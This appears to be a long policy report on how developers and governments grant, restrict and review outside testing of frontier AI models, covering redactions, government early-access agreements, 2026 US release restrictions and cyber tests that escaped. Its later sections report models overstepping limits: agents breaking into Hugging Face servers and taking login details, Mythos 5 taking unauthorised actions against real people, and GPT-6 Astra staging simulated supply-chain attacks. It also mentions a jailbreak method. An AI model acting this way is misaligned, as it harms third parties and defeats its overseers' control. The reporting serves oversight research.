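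The clearest documented removals come from the investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which was not a pre-release test. The private report by Wijk and colleagues quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed 30 excerpts in the public version. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of the name one agent had given itself, which appears in the public version as "PHASEONE[big]". The investigators gave intellectual property as the reason but did not explain what a competitor could have learned from the name.

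In addition to the redactions, OpenAI's feedback led the investigators to correct the report and edit its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. This is the closest thing to a documented case of softening, although the investigators stood by their main claims and some of the edits may have made the report more accurate. Without the earlier drafts, readers can't tell which changes favoured the company.

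Redwood Research points out that the agreed scope had already ruled out some subjects, including the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI could comment on the outside testers' account of the incident. It also published its own account, which drew partly on their work, but they did not see it before publication and had no chance to correct it.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's autumn 2026 assessment were arguably more serious because they removed most of the key evidence, although METR could tell readers that evidence was missing.

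### What the restrictions protect

Some of OpenAI's terms clearly help prevent theft. The duty to guard against leaks and the open-ended protection of trade secrets cover technical knowledge that a rival or a hostile state might want. Restrictions on publishing outputs may help too, since a competitor could use raw reasoning to train its own model. But the same terms also cover a simple test score or a warning that a model behaves deceptively, which would be almost useless to a thief.

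The excerpts contain nothing aimed at preventing misuse. If a researcher found a way to defeat a public model's safeguards, the exceptions would allow them to publish the full method. The main protection against this is testers' own judgement. The Canadian paper on selective disclosure cited by the UK AI Security Institute also argues for withholding test material, because publishing it can spoil later tests if developers train models on it. Governments can also impose limits, and CAISI's public reports stopped in 2026.

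Other terms, including the ban on commercial use, the secrecy about customers and finances, and the confidentiality of the contract, mainly serve OpenAI's business interests and do little to keep model weights safe. Communications staff also had a role in approving METR's reports, which suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI cared about how the public would receive them. METR's account of the review does not support the idea that OpenAI used it to improve its image.

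OpenAI defends its review of testers' reports as a way to share sensitive information with testers without making it public, and to catch factual errors. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures. Developers can also know things that testers don't. During the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, OpenAI warned METR about a bug that might have affected the results. OpenAI also says it offers to pay all its outside assessors and that payment never depends on what they find.

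These are good reasons to let a developer read a draft, correct mistakes and ask for specific redactions, but less convincing reasons to give it a general right to refuse publication. Four major developers joined METR's Frontier Risk Report without a veto over the whole text, so that right is not always needed to get developers to take part.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for published assessments to disclose the system tested, its tools, the testing methods and the resources available. For an unreleased version, a tester could need OpenAI's permission to publish any of these, so meeting OpenAI's own standards may also depend on its approval.

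## How government institutes gained early access, 2023 to May 2026

In early 2023 no government had an agreement to test frontier models before release. By May 2026 the US institute had agreements with five leading developers, and the UK institute had tested more than 30 models. Both institutes still depended on the developers' cooperation.

### The promises of 2023

The first promises of early access came from a meeting at 10 Downing Street in May 2023. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let a British task force test their latest models before release. In June he announced that they had committed to "early or priority access".

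Officials asked for the models' weights, and the labs refused. The labs had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from hostile actors, and if one government got the weights, others could ask for them too. The officials soon realised that they could run their tests through a chat interface and dropped the request. They privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

This is one of the few documented cases in which theft protection limited what a government tester received, and it came almost two years before Anthropic's ASL-3 controls. The limit did the testers little harm at the time. TIME reported that even in January 2025, the UK institute lacked the expertise and infrastructure to study a frontier model's weights. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said the institute would "ask again, more intensely" if it came to need the weights.

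The government also worried that companies would watch its tests, since a developer that knew the questions could adjust a model to pass. As a compromise, the labs agreed not to log the tests on their servers or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information.

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Several governments and nine developers, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, endorsed a statement on testing, which appears in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, and acknowledged that models should be tested both before and after release. No company committed in the statement to handing over a particular model.

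Ministers and officials described the outcome in stronger terms. In its summary of the summit, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next models before release.

In a statement a week later, published as the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a minister welcomed companies' commitments to allow tests before release and said the companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation" of their next models.

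Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, was more careful when MPs questioned him. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he confirmed that the companies had agreed to tests for extreme risks, but added that in theory they could "walk away from it tomorrow". He also said that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it, which meant a chat interface for a chatbot, fine-tuning for a model that customers could fine-tune, and the full model if the developer planned to publish the weights.

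Clifford used this principle to explain why the UK was not asking for weights "at this stage". He did not mention the earlier refusal that TIME later reported, but he told the MPs that commercial, intellectual property and security concerns made the access agreements very complex. So security was already affecting the negotiations in 2023.

### The dispute of spring 2024

By February 2024, some companies were pressing the UK institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if testers found a flaw, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied that the companies had agreed to government tests before release and that the institute was now carrying them out.

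According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, Politico reported that spring that Google DeepMind was the only leading lab to have shared models with the institute before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without giving the institute time to test it.

The labs gave different reasons. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Unnamed people at other labs mentioned the risks of leaking trade secrets and delaying releases. Preventing theft was therefore one of several reported reasons, and the evidence for it is second-hand and anonymous.

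It is also unclear whether the labs had broken a promise. Readers of the newsletter pointed out that the Bletchley statement contained no specific commitments, and the editors rewrote their opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly. But in their published replies, the labs did not deny making a commitment.

On 17 April the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, refused to tell MPs which models the institute was testing, calling the information "highly commercially sensitive", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). In May, the committee that had questioned Clifford called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish its reasons. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the committee also wanted a list of the models tested, a summary of the findings, and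 any changes that developers had refused to make.

The committee's chair, Greg Clark, went further than the Bletchley text by describing an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to the institute, as quoted in WiredGov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. The government responded in January 2025 by promising to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

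The AI Security Institute's capacity may have limited early testing too. In *Our fourth progress report*, Hogarth wrote that the responsible department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had disclosed one pre-release test of a frontier model. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later identified as one of those the institute had tested early. Hogarth also reported "real engagement" from the leading companies.

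### The US agreements and the joint tests

Soon after the dispute, Anthropic gave the UK institute early access to a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute tested it before the model's release in June 2024 and shared the results with its US counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online post about the release, argues that this access was probably shallow. Anthropic described its methods for getting past the model's refusals as internal research techniques, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters.

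On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding. They partly answered Meta's objection that American companies should deal with their own government, but Meta was not a party to them.

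The US institute planned to work closely with the UK institute on feedback to the companies, and the two soon tested models together. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers a model released on 22 October 2024, and its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers one released on 5 December. The institutes had access to each model for "a limited period". TIME reports that in one joint test, a version of Claude did better than any model the institutes had tested before at software tasks that might speed up AI research. Testers could also routinely get round its safeguards.

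### New names and wider agreements

The UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025. Later that year the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Some testing became deeper after the changes. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent using helpful-only versions of the models and the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor. UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control a user's session remotely or impersonate the user. CAISI combined these flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

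Access did not grow steadily. Google DeepMind had been the most cooperative lab in the 2024 dispute, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving UK AISI access first. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* describes an open letter that followed in August. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had shared the model with the institute, but TIME confirmed that it had not done so before release.

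A parliamentary question in January 2026 suggests that Google DeepMind did give early access to its next major model, Gemini 3. The questioner asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. The minister declined to answer, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic was then keeping Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability, but still shared it with a foreign government's testers.

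On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but NIST did not list the terms that changed. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes the five companies with agreements as every major US frontier lab, but that description omits Meta.

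Despite its partners, CAISI's institutional position was somewhat insecure. It had no permanent legal standing, and its director Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days when White House officials raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic.

### How many tests came before release

In November 2024, Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that the UK institute had tested 16 models. TIME reported that the institute had tested at least three models before launch, naming Gemini Ultra, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Counting the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet separately makes four.

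By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It had therefore tested about as many in its second year as in its first. The government has not published how many of these models the institute tested before release, so it is unclear from the total whether early access became more common.

CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but one model could have several, and NIST did not say how many covered unreleased models. The two institutes' totals also overlap because they tested some models jointly.

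### Testing with classified information

Under the 2023 compromise, UK testers had to use harmless substitutes for secret material. Irving told TIME that a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

This works well for general skills, such as planning an experiment, but less well for specific facts. A tester who wants to know whether a model can fill a gap in a nuclear weapon design may have to include secret information in the question and check the answer against secret data. Doing that on a company's servers would expose the secrets to the company and to anyone who broke into its systems.

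CAISI's 2026 agreements support tests in classified environments, where approved staff can handle classified material. Specialists from across government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. In 2023, Clifford told MPs that private companies lacked this kind of expertise.

NIST did not explain how the models reach these environments. A developer might have to install a copy of the weights on a government system, which is close to what the labs refused the UK in 2023. If so, a government with strong enough security could get access that labs would otherwise refuse in order to protect the weights from theft.

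### Private evaluators over the same years

Private evaluators had little early access at the start of 2024. METR's informal pilots in 2023 had not led to regular testing before release. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, METR had done only an initial exploration of how well the model could work on its own.

| Period | Government institutes | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The UK obtained promises of early access and negotiated terms | METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in informal pilots |
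| Early 2024 | The UK disclosed a test of one frontier model before release | Several outside groups tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, with control over its filters |
| Mid to late 2024 | The UK tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet; both institutes tested its upgrade and o1 | METR explored Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a few days each with o1-preview and o1-mini |
| 2025 | UK AISI received helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | METR tested GPT-5 for three weeks; several organisations could read its raw reasoning |
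| January to May 2026 | UK AISI tested Mythos Preview; CAISI extended its agreements to five companies | METR assessed the best internal models of four companies |

Governments did not simply replace private evaluators, whose access also grew. The institutes gained standing agreements with more developers and could test with classified information, but neither has publicly described a study of models inside the labs as broad as METR's in early 2026.

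Few private organisations benefited, however, and an institute's agreement with a developer gives the others no access.

### What the agreements leave out

No public account of these agreements describes a legal duty to submit a model. The US memoranda of 2024 covered "major new models", but NIST's announcement did not define the term. In October 2025 a British minister still described UK AISI's testing as a "voluntary collaboration", almost a year after Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. Irving acknowledged to TIME that a voluntary system made it important to stay on good terms with the labs. That gives an institute a reason not to complain publicly when a developer withholds a model.

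The day before CAISI announced its new agreements, the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering mandatory reviews of AI models before release. SecureWorld pointed out that nobody had defined how such reviews would work alongside the voluntary agreements.

The announcements also don't mention a minimum testing time. The agreements may contain an undisclosed one, but the published testing periods for Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026 were about a week or less, so any minimum was probably short.

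The announcements also don't give the institutes a right to publish. Ilott and Leung wrote that the UK institute could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. For its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

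The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, made more of this work public. It showed, for example, that models' success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But the report combined results from many models and was not meant to compare particular models or developers, so readers could not use it to judge a specific release. The institute withheld details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. It also often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings, for what TIME described as security and intellectual property reasons.

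## Restricted releases and national security orders since April 2026

By May 2026, government testers could examine many frontier models before release. In the following months, the US government began to influence who could use the strongest models, who could test them, and what its institute could publish.

### Mythos Preview and the executive order of 2 June

The first restriction was a developer's own decision. In the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against a general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities." It gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, to keep a powerful hacking tool away from people who might misuse it. The restriction applied to customers but not testers, and UK AISI published results on the model within a week.

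President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos the same day.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Taking part is voluntary, and the relevant section does not authorise a mandatory licence.

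Thirty days is about 21 business days, slightly more than the EU Code's example of a suitable testing period and much more than most outside testers had received. But the order does not define "trusted partner". If the term includes outside testers, a developer that follows the process may have to keep a model from them while the government examines it.

CAISI had agreements with five developers by then, but the order doesn't mention CAISI. Its parent agency, NIST, has a consulting role in designing the process but is not among the bodies the NSA's director must consult about individual models.

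An earlier draft set a 90-day review period. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, welcomed the cut to 30 days. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), he said the government would review only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not "incremental version numbers of existing models".

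### The pause in CAISI's reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The pause was meant to last while the administration carried out the executive order. It came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

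A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but she did not confirm or explain the pause. Rivalry between agencies may have contributed to it. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

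In a letter dated 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science policy director to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its research (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He supported the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together.

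CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July and, later that month, a joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The pause therefore either ended within about six weeks or did not cover Chinese models.

Readers may have lost less than the news of the pause suggested. Both CAISI reports that Budd cited were about DeepSeek, and the US institute's detailed pre-release reports on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from 2024. The GLM-5.2 assessment included results for some American models. But neither July report focused on a new American model, so it is unclear whether CAISI could publish a report on one.

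### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, along with Claude Fable 5, a version for general use with stronger safeguards. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter ordering the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

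Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

The administration said it feared that the models could reach the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia or be used for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter contained no specific details. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. Anthropic described the method as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

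In the weeks before the launch, UK AISI, the US government and several private organisations worked alongside Anthropic's own staff to test these safeguards, attacking them for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged that narrower jailbreaks existed for every safeguard in the industry and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting its models back on sale, but it also had some independent support. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). According to Anthropic, the government had offered only verbal evidence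 of the jailbreak, so outsiders had little basis for judging the government's case.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was still offline, even though it was the version with stronger safeguards. By October Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) referred to Fable 5 as a "general release" model.

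The suspension could lead developers to invite fewer outsiders to look for jailbreaks, because one report of a narrow jailbreak might take a product off the market. RUSI reports that Anthropic and the White House began working on a framework for rating the severity of such flaws. A clear scale could make developers less wary of outside testing, because they would know which findings might lead to a recall.

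### GPT-5.6 Sol and the unpublished framework

The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to users the government had approved, Semafor reported. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on those terms on 26 June, with about 20 customers at first, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release with stronger safeguards. It said that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold but might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and it cited a "broader step change in capabilities". The government's request explains OpenAI's choice of customers better than it explains the decision to release the model in stages.

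Outside testers evaluated Sol despite the restriction. METR published its evaluation on the day OpenAI announced the model, and UK AISI had tested the safeguards before launch. Private red teams continued their work during the limited preview, which gave them extra time before the general release in July.

When the White House made its request, the agencies had not finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. They had until 1 August to define a covered frontier model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but had not released it.

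Without the text, outsiders can't check whether it gives independent testers a role or how long they might have to wait. They also can't compare the government's later requests with its rules. For example, Sacks had said the reviews would not cover incremental versions, but by late September an administration official described a policy for every new frontier model.

### How UK AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1

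Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without letting UK AISI test it first. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the decision had caused concern in the British government and at the institute. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access.

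Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model that UK AISI did not test before release. That is doubtful, because Politico reported in 2024 that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it. Mythos 5.1 was still a clear break with recent practice, because UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, even though Anthropic restricted access to both.

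Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. It said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access "as quickly as possible". This suggested that the government had a role in the decision, but Anthropic did not say in the announcement why a foreign tester had to wait along with foreign customers.

Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

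A senior administration official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said another reason was that "they're American companies", and that the same policy had applied to "every new frontier model".

That last claim is hard to reconcile with events earlier in the year. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, when the US government was also testing them. The official may have meant a policy that began with the June order or the August framework, but there is no rule about British testers in the public order or the official's published remarks.

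The exact date of the White House's request is also unclear. Politico's report suggests that Anthropic had followed it, but Mythos 5.1 came out about three weeks before the request became public. The best-supported explanation is that Anthropic withheld the model because of US government policy, not its own decision about the British institute.

### Whether British testing resumed

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to a Reuters account in the Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

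The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI would keep its early access. He had lobbied for the change, according to the Telegraph, and he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He said he was "very confident" that the UK could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg pressed him on how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

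The tests that followed are better evidence of a reversal than the minister's assurance. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published two days later, reviews the system card, whose alignment chapter has a section on UK AISI's testing. UK AISI almost certainly ran those tests before release, since the results are in the system card. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so alignment results for Mythos are also some evidence about Fable, but they don't show whether UK AISI tested Fable 5.2's filters.

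UK AISI's cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, is weaker evidence. OpenAI released the model in November, and the institute does not say when it received access, so the test may have begun after the release.

The table shows what UK AISI tested during the months of restrictions.

| Model | Release in 2026 | What UK AISI tested | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, selected partners | Cyber abilities of two checkpoints | Yes, for the first checkpoint |
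| Claude Fable 5 | June | Safeguards | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Cyber abilities, with safeguards disabled | Dates of the cyber tests unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June preview, July general release | Cyber safeguards | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September, US organisations | No pre-release test | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Alignment and cyber abilities | Very likely for alignment, which is in the system card |
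| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Alignment | Very likely, as it is in the system card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Cyber abilities, with safeguards disabled | Unclear |

The known gap is therefore one model. UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra became public five days after Politico's report. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin (2026). It created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects. OpenAI may have shared Astra before the White House made its request, so the results don't show that the company ignored the request.

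### Who lost access, and who did not

Among government testers, the NSA gained the most, because it sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. CAISI continued testing but lost some freedom to publish, at least for a time. UK AISI did not take part in pre-release testing of one important model and learned that a US government request could shut it out of testing others.

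The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the June order, under which access depends on a classified threshold. But the Act covers models on the EU market, so it would probably not have given Europeans access to a model that Anthropic offered only to US organisations.

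Private evaluators lost less access than foreign governments did. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Anthropic's system card, but UK AISI did not. The restriction on Mythos 5.1 therefore did not leave testing to the US government alone. METR also contributed a report on the capabilities of Mythos 5.2.

The June suspension posed a different problem for private evaluators because it applied to people by nationality, wherever they worked. An American organisation with a British or Indian researcher would have had to keep that person away from the models. Anthropic mentioned no exemption for testers in its statement. A lasting rule could have badly disrupted an organisation with only a few specialists.

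Foreign researchers with ordinary accounts lost little at first, because they had had Fable 5 for only three days and few could have begun serious studies. Uncertainty about future access is the larger problem, because a project that depends on a closed American model may last months, and the June order showed that even researchers in allied countries could lose access overnight. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models.

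The public may also learn less about American models' hacking abilities. Under the order, agencies can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but need not publish even a summary. A developer could announce that its model had passed a government review without the public knowing what the test involved or how well the model had done. UK AISI's published work provides some of this information, so Britain's temporary loss of access also mattered to people outside Britain.

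### The administration's case and the objections

A model that finds unknown software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them. The administration's main argument is that if the government receives such a model first, it can find and fix flaws in important systems before more people have the same tool. The June order also set up a clearing house to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes.

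Huston called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sacks argued that a 30-day review would let companies take part without delaying their releases. This is plausible if the review runs alongside other preparations, but less so if outside testers and partners have to wait until it ends.

The argument about timing is also a better reason to delay access for customers than for UK AISI. Each extra tester creates some risk of a leak, but the institute is part of an allied government, had tested restricted models before, and finds flaws in safeguards that developers can fix before release. If the US government needed a head start, it could have asked UK AISI to begin later or to hold back its results. The officials quoted in the press did not explain why those options would not have been enough.

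Several critics criticized the process more than the goal. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the administration was "deciding company by company" who could use the newest models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

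The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director's two roles. The director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch mistakes. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

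This proposal would provide a second opinion from outside the agencies in charge while keeping classified tests secret. It would not help foreign institutes, and the assessors would still work under contract to the government whose judgement they were checking.

In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reports fears in the UK that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI, leaving Britain dependent on US reviews. The October reversal eased that worry, but it came through lobbying and political contacts, and nobody has published a rule that would prevent another request.

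### Whether the labs' own theft protection played a part

None of the stated reasons for these limits was a developer's fear that outside testers would steal its model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to prevent misuse. By November, Anthropic was handling that risk more routinely, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Everyone could use Fable 5.2, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards.

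The June suspension more closely resembles protection against theft, because the government wanted to keep a powerful technology from foreign intelligence services. But the letter restricted people who used the models through Anthropic's service, and Anthropic mentioned no attempt to steal the weights in its account. The company also opposed the measure, so the suspension is hard to attribute to its own security policy.

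The executive order includes theft protection as a condition for giving the government access. Developers can share covered models subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These terms support the view that good security makes deeper access possible. They may also favour testers with the resources of an intelligence agency over smaller organisations that could not meet similar requirements.

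The White House's request is the more direct explanation for Anthropic not sharing Mythos 5.1 with UK AISI, though a hidden motive is easier to imagine here than in the other cases. UK AISI had disclosed in August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people during the institute's cyber tests, so Anthropic might have wanted better test containment before sharing the next model. Anthropic's announcement did not mention this. Anthropic also let UK AISI test a newer model, Mythos 5.2, within about two months, which is evidence against a lasting objection to the institute's security.

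## Cyber tests that reached real systems, and the controls that followed

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI disclosed that AI models had broken into real computer systems or targeted real people during tests of their hacking ability. Several of these incidents happened in environments that outside testers ran, so the response changed the conditions such testers work under. Most of the new rules are meant to contain tests rather than prevent theft.

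### Why testers lower safeguards and allow internet access

Testers have to run a model without its cyber filters to learn what it could do for someone who got past them. UK AISI switched the filters off for this reason. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the Claude models tested at Irregular also ran without the filters, but these models kept their safety training and were not helpful-only versions.

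Internet access makes a test more realistic, because human attackers go online for tools and information. Irregular argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that scenarios without internet access are sometimes too artificial to show how criminals might use a model after its release.

With the filters off and the connection open, little besides its instructions and its own restraint stops a skilled hacking model from reaching other people's computers. Anthropic points out that hacking exercises also encourage persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and that testers run them thousands of times. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so a tester who checked only a sample of the records would probably miss them.

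Tasks that a model can't solve add to the risk that a test will reach real systems. OpenAI's incident took place during a benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). At UK AISI, a faulty prompt led agents in some runs to conclude that they could not succeed within the permitted scope.

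### Who noticed, and what harm followed

The table combines the developers' disclosures with UK AISI's *Incident Report* and, for Meta, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026).

| Test | Who noticed | How soon | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in on 16 July; OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July | OpenAI noticed 9 days after agents found Hugging Face login details | Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took login details and some private data |
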